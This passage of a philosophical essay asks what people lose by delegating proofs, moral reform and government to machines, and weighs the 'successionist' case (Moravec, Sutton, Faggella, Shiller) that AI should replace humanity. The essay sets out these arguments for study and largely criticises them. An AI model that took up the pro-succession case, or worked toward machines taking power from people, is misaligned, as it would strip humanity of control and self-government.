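Most people never understand the proofs that mathematicians publish, but Lederman suggests why they might still lose something if machines produced proofs that no one understood. He feels part of humanity's effort to advance knowledge because he understands enough of the best work, even though he can't follow its details. He fears that machines' work would become as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. At present, a person who can't follow a proof can ask someone for a simplified account, and that person can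 ask an expert, but there would be no expert to ask about the ten-million-line proof.

This does not show that a theorem is worth less when a machine proves it. The substitution test requires the product to stay the same. If a human mathematician would have explained the proof and the machine did not, the machine's product is worse. If a human had written the same ten million lines and died without explaining them, everyone else would be no better off than with the machine's proof.

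People could also go on seeking. The medallists worry that once a machine has solved a problem, mathematicians will drop it before it has led to new ideas. That may well happen if universities reward only new theorems. But people could still investigate why the conjecture is true, without fearing that it is false. Half a century after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer, nobody has found a proof that a person could check without one. Some mathematicians would still like such a proof, and finding it would be a real discovery.

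Perhaps the machine could explain its own proof. Woit says that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into documents like the one the committee was withholding. If such explanations became good enough, mathematicians could understand the theorem after some work, but they would have missed the chance to find the explanation themselves.

There may also be no explanation that a human could grasp, because some truths may have only very long proofs. In that case, mathematicians would lose nothing to the machine except an already mistaken hope of finding a proof they could understand.

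## Moral advancement and self-government

A bank can rely on a theorem that nobody understands, but it is less clear that a society can advance morally by obeying rules whose point none of its members can see. "Moral progress" may mean that the world has become morally better, for example because there is less cruelty, or that people have become morally better in how they judge and act. The two often happen together, but machines might bring about the first without the second.

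### Better outcomes and better people

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish three senses of "moral progress". In the weakest sense, any morally welcome change counts, even a fall in disease because a parasite happened to die out. In a stronger sense, people have to bring the change about, but their motives don't matter. When the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship in AD 212, for example, he apparently wanted more taxes and bigger armies. In the fullest sense, people also have to exercise or improve their moral powers, such as their ability to reason about right and wrong. Buchanan and Powell don't count changes of the first kind as moral progress.

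Philip Kitcher is more willing to call accidental improvements progress, since he thinks most past progress happened blindly. But in *Moral Progress* (2021) he also describes a better method, in which people look for problems by listening to those whom existing arrangements hurt, then ask what everyone affected would accept in a well-informed discussion where each tried to accommodate the others. A machine might predict the result of such a discussion without anyone holding it.

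In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer doubts that the difference between welcome change and moral improvement matters much. He argues that people became healthier and safer by cooperating for the sake of health and safety, so even these gains result from moral action. An American's chance of being killed by lightning has fallen thirty-seven-fold since the start of the twentieth century, thanks to forecasting, medicine, education and the move to cities. The philosopher Federico Bina replies that many welcome changes did not result from moral action. The Black Death killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages, which helped to break up feudalism. Making lightning less deadly also didn't require anyone to reject an oppressive norm, whereas ending slavery did.

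Bina values a change more the more it increases people's *agency* and the more their agency produced it. Agency is roughly the ability to consider alternatives, weigh reasons and act on them. If machines freed a country's slaves, the reform would score very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### Two ways to end a cruel practice

Suppose employers in two countries regularly beat their servants. In one country, machine administrators forbid it and detect every offence, so the beatings stop within a week, though most employers think the rule is silly. In the other, servants describe the beatings, some employers become ashamed and argue with the rest, and after thirty years hardly anyone wants to hit a servant.

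The second country's reform looks more stable, because employers in the first would go back to beating servants if the machines broke down. Bina relies largely on considerations like this, saying that people who understand a reform can justify it to others, pass it on and build on it. These are good reasons to prefer the second reform, but they are instrumental. To test whether there is also a non-instrumental reason, we can suppose that the machines will never break down and will forbid every related cruelty too.

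A servant in the first country is then perfectly safe, but she knows that the people around her would beat her if they could. In the second country, people think that nobody should treat her that way. A servant has good reason to want this respect for its own sake, just as people want their friends to be kind out of affection and not because the police are watching. Both countries have the same product if it is only "no beatings", but if it includes being respected, the machines have supplied less, and the substitution test doesn't yet measure the value of the activity.

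We can remove that difference too by supposing that the employers in the first country hide their contempt so well that no servant ever suspects it. The servants' experience is now the same in both countries. Many people will still think the second is better, because its employers are no longer cruel, while those in the first still are but don't act on it. A hedonist will disagree, but anyone who thinks it is bad to be a frustrated sadist, even a harmless one, has already accepted that people's moral condition matters apart from its effects. This leaves open how much it matters, though surely it matters less than ending the beatings.

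### What nobody can do for someone else

These cases suggest an argument that people can't delegate all of moral advancement. A people's moral advancement consists partly in its members acting for good reasons they understand. Someone acts for a reason only if she takes it to count in favour of what she does, and no other person or machine can do that for her. For example, a lawyer can draft an apology and a messenger can deliver it, but neither can be sorry on the offender's behalf.

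The argument still allows people to delegate much of the teaching to machines, as long as they do the learning themselves. Suppose a machine gave the employers a drug that made them feel sick whenever they tried to hit a servant. They would stop, but not for any reason they understood. Suppose instead that the machine collected the servants' testimony, showed it to the employers and answered their excuses one by one. Those who were convinced would hold their reasons as fully as if another human being had persuaded them.

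Sauer could object to the first premise by saying that moral advancement is simply a reduction in wrongdoing and suffering. The argument would then show only that there is something machines can't do for people, not whether it is worth having. The comparison of the two countries gives some reason to think it is worth having.

### Kant's guardians

In "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant defined enlightenment as people's emergence from a *minority* (the legal condition of a child) for which they are themselves to blame. They are to blame when they have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it without someone else's direction. He wrote that it is convenient to have a book that understands for us, a pastor who has a conscience for us and a doctor who decides our diet, and that we don't need to think if we can pay.

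Other people are happy to take over the work as guardians. Kant compared them to farmers who make their cattle stupid, keep them from taking a step outside the walking frame, and then show them the danger of walking alone. He thought the danger was not so great, because people would learn to walk after a few falls, but that one bad fall frightens most of them out of trying again.

Kant also asked whether a council of clergymen could swear to an unalterable creed to keep its guardianship over the people forever. He answered that such a contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it. No generation may prevent later ones from extending their knowledge and correcting their errors, because human nature is meant for such progress. By the same reasoning, citizens could not validly vote to let a machine settle moral questions permanently. Kant allowed a fixed order for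 a short period while people looked for a better one, so he might have accepted a trial of such a machine.

Kant's essay leaves some room for machine government. He wanted people to argue freely in print but obey in the meantime, and he praised Frederick the Great, an absolute monarch, for permitting this. A machine that governed firmly and let everyone criticise it would meet much of what he demanded. The guardians he described also preferred to keep people dependent. A machine need not be designed to do that, but a company that sells moral advice by subscription might prefer its customers to stay dependent.

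### The case for deferring

Moral education takes time, and victims keep suffering in the meantime. Suppose employers beat 10,000 servants a year, once each, and persuasion steadily reduces this number to zero over thirty years. That is 150,000 more beatings than under an immediate ban. The servants already knew that beating them was wrong, so they have nothing to learn from the delay, and it would be monstrous to ask them to endure it so that their employers could become better people.

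Moral persuasion can take thirty years, even among people who are more willing to listen than most, as the Quakers were. John Woolman, a Quaker in colonial New Jersey, began to object to slavery in the 1740s, after his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He spent much of his life travelling to talk to slave-owning Quakers. In 1758, the Quakers' Philadelphia Yearly Meeting acted against members who bought and sold slaves, but it didn't require members to free the people they held until 1776.

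However, reformers can often ban a practice and persuade people at the same time. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children. Support for hitting had been falling since the 1960s, and it kept falling afterwards. This shows that a ban need not stop people from learning, though it doesn't show that the ban changed anyone's mind. A ban may even help people learn, since employers who can no longer beat their servants have less reason to defend the practice. So the servants' claim to a quick ban is a reason to let the machines act at once, but not a reason to stop trying to persuade the employers.

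People also defer to better moral judges already, and sometimes they should. In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Karen Jones describes Peter, who lives in a shared house and can't see why the women there consider some prospective housemates sexist. The women have more experience of sexism and judge it more reliably, so Peter ought to take their word. On the other side, Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong, and believes her without thinking further. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but Hills thinks she still doesn't understand why.

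Both seem right. Peter has to decide now, and trusting the women will probably lead him to the right decision. If he keeps listening to them, he may begin to notice what they notice. Eleanor has plenty of time but doesn't use it. Deference is least worrying when a decision is urgent or when deferring is the start of learning, and people could defer to a machine adviser in either case.

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu made the best-known proposal for such an adviser in "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018). The user tells the machine which moral principles and values matter to her. It gathers the relevant facts, applies her principles more consistently than she could, and recommends what to do. They argue that this respects her autonomy and even increases it, because she acts on her own values with fewer mistakes and biases. With colleagues, they suggested in 2024 that a language model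 trained on her own writing could help her find out what her values are.

An adviser that starts from its user's values can still improve them, because pointing out an inconsistency can be a powerful criticism. Woolman's argument against slavery worked on Quakers partly because they already believed that there is something of God in everyone, and he showed them that they were not living by it. A machine could have pointed this out too. It would have been less able to persuade a slave-owner with no such belief, and might only have made him more consistent in defending slavery.

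Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) object that the user of Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser can remain passive once she has entered her values. They propose a Socratic assistant that asks for her reasons, supplies facts, points out contradictions and leaves the conclusion to her. This comes closer to what Kant wanted, but it only works if people are willing to answer the questions, and someone in a hurry will prefer the adviser that just tells her what to do.

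Recent experiments suggest that many people would listen to moral advice from a machine. In "AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise", Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, not whether it was right. If most people in a country approved of beating servants, an adviser who was popular there would probably approve of it too.

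People may also be following advice when they think they are reasoning for themselves. Krügel and colleagues (2023) showed people advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their answers even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that several language models tended to answer "no" to moral questions however the question was worded, so a user might get opposite advice by asking whether to stay silent instead of whether to speak up. The much stronger models released since then may have lost that bias. Krügel and colleagues' finding may well hold for longer, since it concerns people.

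Pope Leo XIV also raises a political objection in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching) about AI. He says that a more moral AI is not enough if only a few people decide what its morality is, because whoever controls the systems will impose their own moral vision on everyone else. He thinks communities must be able to debate that morality openly. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser partly meets this objection by letting users choose their own values, but someone still has to decide which values to offer.

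### Government by a better judge

Suppose a machine would govern a country better than its citizens do. Schools would improve, courts would become fairer, and nobody could bribe the machine. Suppose also that it would never treat people worse later, so the usual fear about gradual disempowerment doesn't arise. Citizens who still refused to let it govern would have to think that governing themselves is valuable apart from its results.

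Some people have said as much about foreign rule. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, said that he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. But colonial governments were rarely that good, and people may have refused them only because they didn't trust them. A political version of Nozick's result machine avoids this problem. It enacts exactly the laws citizens would have chosen after a full debate, and everyone knows that it does. Citizens would save a great deal of time. If they lost anything, it would be their own part in making the laws.

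In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines a citizen replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. Leo XIV similarly rejects the assumption that technical power automatically confers a right to govern. These points weaken the expert's claim to rule, but they don't yet show that self-government is good.

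Niko Kolodny's "Rule Over None II" (2014) argues that democracy is valuable because it supports equality. People have to live under common rules, and democracy lets them do so without some being inferior to others. This is a good objection to rule by a human expert or by a machine that a company controls. It is much weaker against rule by a machine that nobody controls, because all citizens would be equally subject to it and none would rank above another.

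Someone who still objects to that machine probably values authorship. An adult whose guardian chose her job, home and husband might have a better life than she would have made for herself, but most of us would still think she had lost something. Similarly, citizens who make their own laws can regard a reform as their doing and an injustice as their responsibility. The comparison is imperfect, because a citizen has one vote among millions and may lose every time. But she can take part without deciding the outcome, as a singer in a large choir does, and she can try again after losing a vote.

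In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that even an all-seeing good despot would be bad for his subjects, because people who never take part in public decisions become passive and stop thinking about them. A supporter of the instrumental view can accept this argument, since it concerns the effects of government on people's minds. But in *On Liberty* (1859), Mill had defended despotism over "barbarians", provided it aimed to improve them. *On Progress* (Wilkinson, 2025) lists *On Liberty* among works that used progress to justify colonial rule, and describes the worry that the idea of progress encourages people who think they are ahead to dominate everyone else. A machine with better moral judgement than ours would have the superiority that colonial governors only claimed. Anyone who thinks the governors would have been wrong to rule even if they had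 been superior has the same reason to object to rule by the machine.

The instrumental reply is that political power is power over other people, and nobody has a basic claim to that. Richard Arneson, who has long defended this view, thinks we should judge a form of government by its results, and that democracy is justified as long as it does better than the alternatives. He can explain why rule by experts seems wrong, since actual experts disagree with one another, serve their friends, know too little about other people's lives and are hard to remove. The political result machine has none of these faults, so on his view citizens would lose nothing by using it except whatever they enjoyed or learned from politics.

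Arneson's reply is convincing where a majority would harm a minority. If the citizens would vote to let employers go on beating servants, the servants shouldn't have to suffer so that the citizens can keep their authorship. His reply is less convincing about choices that have no best answer. Wilkinson sets out Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality conflict, and that there is no common standard for weighing a gain in one against a loss in the other. How much growth to give up for shorter working hours, or which parts of its history a country should commemorate, may be questions of this sort. If Berlin was right, citizens who handed such questions to a machine would lose their authorship without getting better answers, because there would be no standard by which the machine's answers were better.

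### Integral human development

The Catholic Church teaches that a people's progress has to be partly its own work. Paul VI wrote *Populorum Progressio* (1967) when many former colonies had just become independent. He held that authentic development can't be merely economic and must promote the good of each person and of the whole person. Catholic writers call this *integral human development*, and it includes moral, cultural and spiritual growth as well as enough food.

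Paul VI considered each person "the chief architect of his own success or failure", although others can help or hinder. He applied the same idea to peoples. He held that countries receiving aid are entitled to manage their own affairs and choose their own form of government, and he wanted all peoples to become "the artisans of their destiny". He valued literacy partly because it enables people to act for themselves.

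He still asked rich countries to send poor ones money, teachers and engineers. "We must make haste," he wrote, because too many people were suffering. A foreign clinic that saves children is compatible with integral development, but a plan under which foreigners permanently made all the decisions would threaten it, even if it made everyone rich.

Later documents apply the idea to AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) welcomes scientific progress and says that AI should serve the integral development of people and society. It says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves open what later systems might do. Leo XIV writes more firmly that AI systems have no moral conscience, because they don't judge good and evil or bear responsibility for the consequences, and that they don't grow through choices, mistakes and forgiveness as people do. He fears that technical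 progress without moral progress would give people more without making them better. His example of real moral progress is the abolition of slavery, which he calls "a transformation of conscience" as well as a change in the law.

Leo illustrates the difference with two biblical building projects. The builders of the Tower of Babel wanted to make a name for themselves and ended up unable to understand one another. Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section, and in Leo's reading this restored the people's relationships before it restored the walls. A machine that put up the walls overnight would have protected the city just as well, but the families would not have worked together. If an army had been approaching, the families should still have used the machine, and Paul VI's call for haste suggests he would have agreed.

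Leo also relies on *subsidiarity*, the principle that higher authorities shouldn't take over what individuals, families and local communities can do for themselves. He points out that in digital matters the highest authority is often a technology company rather than the state. Subsidiarity would permit a machine to coordinate a national vaccination campaign, which no village could do alone, but would count against letting it decide how each village cares for its old people.

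The account depends on religious premises. Paul VI holds that people should develop their abilities because God calls them to, and that their final goal is union with God. Leo treats democracy as a means of contributing to the common good, not as an end. But the claim that acting responsibly is part of a full human life doesn't require belief in God. Perfectionists make a similar claim about individuals, and the popes extend it to peoples.

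This account is in some tension with Kant's. Kant's list of guardians included the pastor, and Leo holds that conscience must accept certain truths. A Catholic can answer that people have to accept these truths with their own understanding and will, so the Church teaches people without thinking for them. That is a fair answer, but it also applies to machines. Leo may be right that a machine has no conscience, but an employer who learned from one why he shouldn't beat his servants would still have learned it.

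## Machines as humanity's successors

In every case of delegation so far, people have received the results of the machines' work. Some writers look forward to a time when there may be no people left to receive them. A *successor* is a machine, or a civilisation of machines, that carries on in humanity's place. It would do science for its own purposes and make art for its own enjoyment, and supporters of the idea hope it would be more just than we are. If advancement is valuable for its own sake, it may not seem to matter whether humans are the ones advancing.

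### Mind children and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea famous in *Mind Children* (1988). Humans pass on culture as well as genes, and Moravec expected machines to inherit the culture and develop it without needing the genes. In *Robot* (1999), he said people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought they could probably arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves first.

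Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons. Humanity has no government or organisation that can decide for everyone how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at human-level intelligence. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he recommends embracing this future "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

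Even if Sutton is right on all four points, they show only that succession will happen. Death is inevitable too, but that doesn't make it good. Patel accepted all four and still wanted to influence what kind of successors there would be.

The entrepreneur Dan Faggella argues that people should want a good enough AI to succeed humanity. According to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines a *worthy successor* as an AI so wise and powerful that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide how life develops from then on. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and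 asked whether a better carrier should take over. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he wouldn't mind if human beings died out, because he thought the human spirit would in a sense live on, since AI systems had learned from human writing.

Other guests hoped to enhance human beings or merge them with machines, and one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said that AI should remain a tool. The guest list shows that people in the industry take the idea seriously, but not how many agree with it.

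### The argument for succession

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument that we should let machines replace us. Together with the claims of Moravec, Sutton and Faggella, it suggests the following reasoning:

1. What matters is how much good the future contains, not who produces or enjoys it.
2. Machines could have lives that go well, and could know and create as much as people do.
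3. Machines could produce more good than people from the same land, energy and materials.
4. So if people gradually made way for such machines, the gains would outweigh anything lost.

Shiller begins with a claim that many people accept, that it would be wrong to heat the planet for our own profit even though the victims would not have existed if we had chosen otherwise. If we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make it much better at a small sacrifice. He calls this the *Future Beneficence Principle*. He also borrows Julian Savulescu's view that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks we should therefore choose an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life.

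Shiller expects artificial lives to be better than ours because evolution shaped humans to survive rather than to be happy. We age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. Engineers could design artificial lives without these problems. If some obstacles make life more meaningful, engineers could include those, and Shiller thinks it very unlikely that evolution has given us the ideal amount of suffering.

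Shiller imagines humanity dying out gradually, with each generation choosing to be smaller than the one before. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. If each generation were half as large as the last, eight billion people would shrink to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Women in South Korea already have fewer children on average than this halving would require.

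The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks, because Savulescu's parents have already decided to have a child and are choosing which one. A couple who could either raise a child of their own or pay for strangers to have a happier one have no obvious reason to pay the strangers. It is also unclear whether benefiting the future is like not harming it. If we ruin the climate, people will exist who have reason to complain, whereas no machine will exist to complain if we never build happy ones. But anyone who relies on this reply must also accept that people who were never born would have no complaint if humanity ended, so humanity's survival would need some other justification.

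### Whether a machine's life can go well

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes how competition could produce an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings in it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Play, music and conversation take time and energy that a rival could spend on work. Machines without such interests might therefore drive out those that have them, and if consciousness didn't help with the work, it might disappear too. The machines could still build things far more complex than anything on Earth today, but nobody would be there to benefit.

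If only welfare has final value, a world of unconscious machines is worth nothing. Someone who values knowledge or beauty apart from welfare might disagree. In 1903, G. E. Moore imagined a very beautiful world and a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist even if nobody could ever see either. By that reasoning, a cathedral built by unconscious machines would have some value. But by 1912 Moore thought that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling. Most people would probably agree with his later view, at least when the alternative is a world in which people enjoy the cathedral.

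The argument for succession therefore depends on whether machines can be conscious, and as of 2026 researchers have no agreed way to find out. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) listed 14 features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this, and thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. Asking a language model whether it is conscious is little help, because it has learned from countless human descriptions of experience and could produce similar ones without having any experience. AI systems have become far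 more capable since 2023, but a system can be very good at mathematics without feeling anything.

Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible. He points out that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, engineers should be able to build creatures that behave as we do. We would be under considerable pressure to think those creatures had experiences too. He accepts that this is open to debate and calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know.

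Even if a machine were conscious, it might not have a life that could go well. At a Harvard panel in September 2026, Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, said that he brings all his experience to every moment, whereas language models are "born anew in every context window", according to Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026). A context window is the text that a model can process at one time. Kernion also joked that a human life might be one long context window. If each conversation had its own conscious subject, a data centre would contain millions of very short lives, none long enough to learn from a misfortune or finish a project. Engineers may solve this by giving machines longer memories.

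Suppose that a machine civilisation would be worth ten times as much as a human one if the machines were conscious, and nothing if they were not. Someone who maximised expected value would prefer the machines if the chance of consciousness exceeded 10%, but should still be willing to wait to find out whether they were conscious. If that took a thousand years, and the machines could then flourish for a million, the delay would reduce what they could achieve by about 0.1%. That is a small sacrifice to avoid the risk of replacing humanity with something worthless. Machines might also be conscious and miserable, in which case replacing humanity would be worse than leaving the world empty.

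### Whether it matters whose good it is

Even if the machines are conscious and happy, the argument assumes that it doesn't matter whose happiness it is. Sutton encourages people to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and the origin of life. Vox's reporter objects that nothing has value from that point of view, because things are valuable *to* someone, and human beings are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who would welcome Bostrom's empty world. But happy machines would also be valuable to themselves, so the objection does not show that we should prefer our survival to theirs.

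The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a better reason. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that we care about humanity's future largely because we love humanity and are attached to the things we value, not because we want the universe to contain as much good as possible. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines people who will live normal lifespans but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler expects that many of them would lose confidence in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see no point in continuing. If he is right, even a painless extinction could make life much worse for the last generations. This matters for Shiller's argument because his principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little.

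Shiller thinks the last human beings would have the company of their artificial offspring. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further and suggests that they could make our lives more meaningful. Scheffler calls the survival of other people after our deaths a *collective afterlife*, and Danaher thinks artificial beings with human-like lives could supply one. How much comfort this gives depends on what a person is working on. A mathematician might be glad that machines would build on her theorems. But a cure for cancer would be no use to beings without cells, and someone who has spent her life preserving her village's wedding songs probably wants people to sing them at weddings.

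Scheffler's view explains why human beings have reason to want humanity to survive, while Johann Frick claims in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) that humanity itself has final value. He mentions its capacities for language and rational thought, its responsiveness to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history. He thinks the right response to this value is to protect and cherish humanity, not to produce as many people as possible. This explains why we might prefer a long human history to a short one with the same number of people.

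In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that we can't preserve humanity without creating more people, because people die, whereas we can cherish the Great Sphinx without making more sphinxes. She compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. This needn't be a serious problem for Frick, because a forester plants trees for the sake of the forest, and we could similarly have reason to create people for the sake of humanity without wanting as many as possible.

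A supporter of succession could reply that machines might have everything on Frick's list of the capacities that make humanity valuable. But that would give us reason to protect the machines as well, not to let them take our place. Similarly, if another country built a monument as fine as the Sphinx, nobody would think it was now all right to demolish the Sphinx. This argument applies conservatism about value, under which a much better replacement could still outweigh the loss.

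Shiller suspects that such attachments are a bias, like favouritism towards one's own race or sex. Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of the same bias in 2015, when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Page called it "speciesism", a word Peter Singer had made famous for ignoring the interests of animals because they aren't human.

Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better if they controlled or even removed human beings. Williams thought that people could resist without first proving that they mattered more in any absolute sense, and that the remaining question would be which side you were on.

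Loyalty to one's own group can't justify everything, since slave-owners were loyal to theirs. But a parent can spend more on her own daughter than on other children without thinking the others matter less, though she would be wrong to steal from them. Similarly, people may want their own kind to continue, but they may not torture conscious machines or ignore their interests. Declining to build humanity's replacements is unlike racism, which harms people who already exist, because a machine that is never built isn't harmed.

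Some critics accuse the supporters of succession of bias in turn. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build a technology they believe is dangerous feel psychological pressure to find a story that makes them heroes, and that succession provides one. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the supporters are wrong. Evolution probably also made humans prefer their own kind, whether or not they should. Since both sides have reasons to distrust their feelings, neither can win the argument by explaining where the other's beliefs came from.

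### Whether a successor could be human

The dispute would change if a machine civilisation counted as humanity. According to *‘Humanity’*, Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord would extend the word to any new moral agents we create. On either definition, humanity could survive the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*.

Finneron-Burns agrees that humanity is more than a biological species. She thinks humanity would be over, even though human beings still existed, if a catastrophe left only one man and one woman who couldn't rebuild the population, if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, or if a world government made every life wretched. Her definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would be extinct in a world of thriving machines.

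Finneron-Burns admits that someone who takes this position has to explain why the bodies matter. Drawing on Williams, she answers that it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots do these things, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This is reasonable, but kinship doesn't depend very closely on what kind of body someone has. She also counts humanity as extinct if everyone has uploaded their minds to computers. Yet we might feel much closer to an upload who remembered her childhood and still loved her brother than to a stranger with a human body who shared none of our culture.

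She also concludes that a future in which intelligent life survives without human beings would be no better than human extinction. This follows from her definition if it means only that humanity is equally extinct either way. But it is very hard to believe if it means that a universe full of happy, creative beings would be no better than an empty one. We could regret the end of humanity and still be glad that other intelligent beings existed.

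The AI researcher in New York relied on a weaker connection when he said the human spirit would survive in machines trained on human writing. Libraries contain human writing too, and nobody would say humanity had survived because its libraries had. To inherit a culture, a successor would at least have to care about what the writing describes.

### Where the comparison with children fails

Moravec and Sutton both compare advanced machines to children, and parents are usually glad when their children surpass them. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay in which Sutton asks whether anyone would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison doesn't depend on shared genes, since adoptive parents love their children just as much. But machines differ from children in how they grow up, who agrees to their creation and whether the older generation can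 live alongside them.

A child feels pain, needs affection and depends on other people for years, which makes it easier to teach her why she shouldn't hurt them. A machine may have none of these experiences. Sutton says that we will understand minds we design, whereas we produce children without understanding how their intelligence works. But engineers train today's systems on vast amounts of data and often can't explain what the systems have learned. Patel points out that if we knew the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we wouldn't hand them power just because they were our descendants. He thinks people should try to give machines good values, as parents do with children, without planning everything the machines will achieve. When Sutton asked whether there were universal values to teach, Patel doubted it, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good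 education.

Consent is a more serious difficulty. A company that builds humanity's successor decides for everyone, including people who would have refused, whereas a couple who have a child decide mostly for their own family. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That is a demanding condition, because it isn't met if the machines that some people build also take resources and power from those who objected. Shiller opposes the use of force, but his argument includes no way to protect a minority that wants to go on having children for ever.

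Parents can also normally expect to live alongside their children, who may care for them in old age. Parents die because they are mortal, not because their children need the space. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, so a successor that replaced it would be more like a child who forces her parents out than one who outlives them.

None of this permits people to mistreat machines. Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If the machines are conscious, he may be right. But people can refuse to enslave machines without making them humanity's successors. They could respect the machines' interests, or decline to create such machines until they knew how to live with them. Wanting some control over powerful machines is also compatible with thinking of them as offspring, since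 society restrains adult children who try to kill people.

### Three futures

Three hypothetical futures last equally long and contain exactly the same knowledge and art. In the first, people produce it all without advanced machines. In the second, people and machines both contribute. In the third, people have died out and machines produce everything. Since the knowledge and art are the same, any difference in value must come from who has them, who produces them or how well those beings' lives go.

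| What matters | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, if the machines are conscious | Machines alone, then both, then people alone | Machines get more welfare from the same resources |
| Welfare, if they are not | Machines alone comes last | Nobody in that future benefits from anything |
| The existence of knowledge and art | All three equal | They contain the same knowledge and art |
| The exercise of human abilities | People alone, then both, then machines alone | The more machines do, the less people may have to do |
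| The survival of a flourishing humanity | People alone and both equal, machines alone last | Humanity survives in only two of them |
| The variety of valuable lives | Both first | Only that future contains people and machines |

Some of these rankings depend on further details. A supporter of the instrumental view will prefer sharing the world with machines that are not conscious only if their help is worth the resources they use. A perfectionist will rank the shared future as highly as the human one if people work just as hard in it, as professional Go players still do. Someone who values rational activity wherever it occurs has no reason to rank machines last, even if human abilities are no longer in use.

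A future with only machines ranks first only for someone who counts the machines' welfare and cares about little else. Even then, it ranks first only if people and machines compete for the same resources. Shiller is thinking of the Earth, where land and energy are limited. But the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. If machines could live elsewhere in the solar system, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to human beings. Even a small reason to preserve humanity would then be enough to favour a future with both people and machines.

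Sharing might not last, however. If machines became much more powerful than people, people could keep the Earth only as long as the machines allowed it, and competition might favour machines that didn't. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an episode of Faggella's own podcast, Joe Carlsmith proposes a different successor, which, as the title suggests, is a wiser civilisation helped by AI rather than a machine that takes over from us. That would give people time to work out how they and machines could live together before either depended on the other's goodwill.

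Shiller accepts that people might preserve a few small human communities for the sake of diversity, but doubts that a larger population would add much. This would keep the species from going extinct, but perhaps not humanity in Finneron-Burns's sense. A thousand people on a reserve, with machines supplying their food and deciding their future, could be as cut off from science and self-government as the last man and woman after a catastrophe. Frick's view also requires more, since he thinks humanity's value gives us reason to ensure that it survives "in a flourishing state".

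## Whether the loss could be made good

Suppose that people survive, stay in charge and live safely alongside their machines, but still lose something valuable by delegating to them, such as the chance to discover things or to be useful. How much this loss matters depends on what people get in return.

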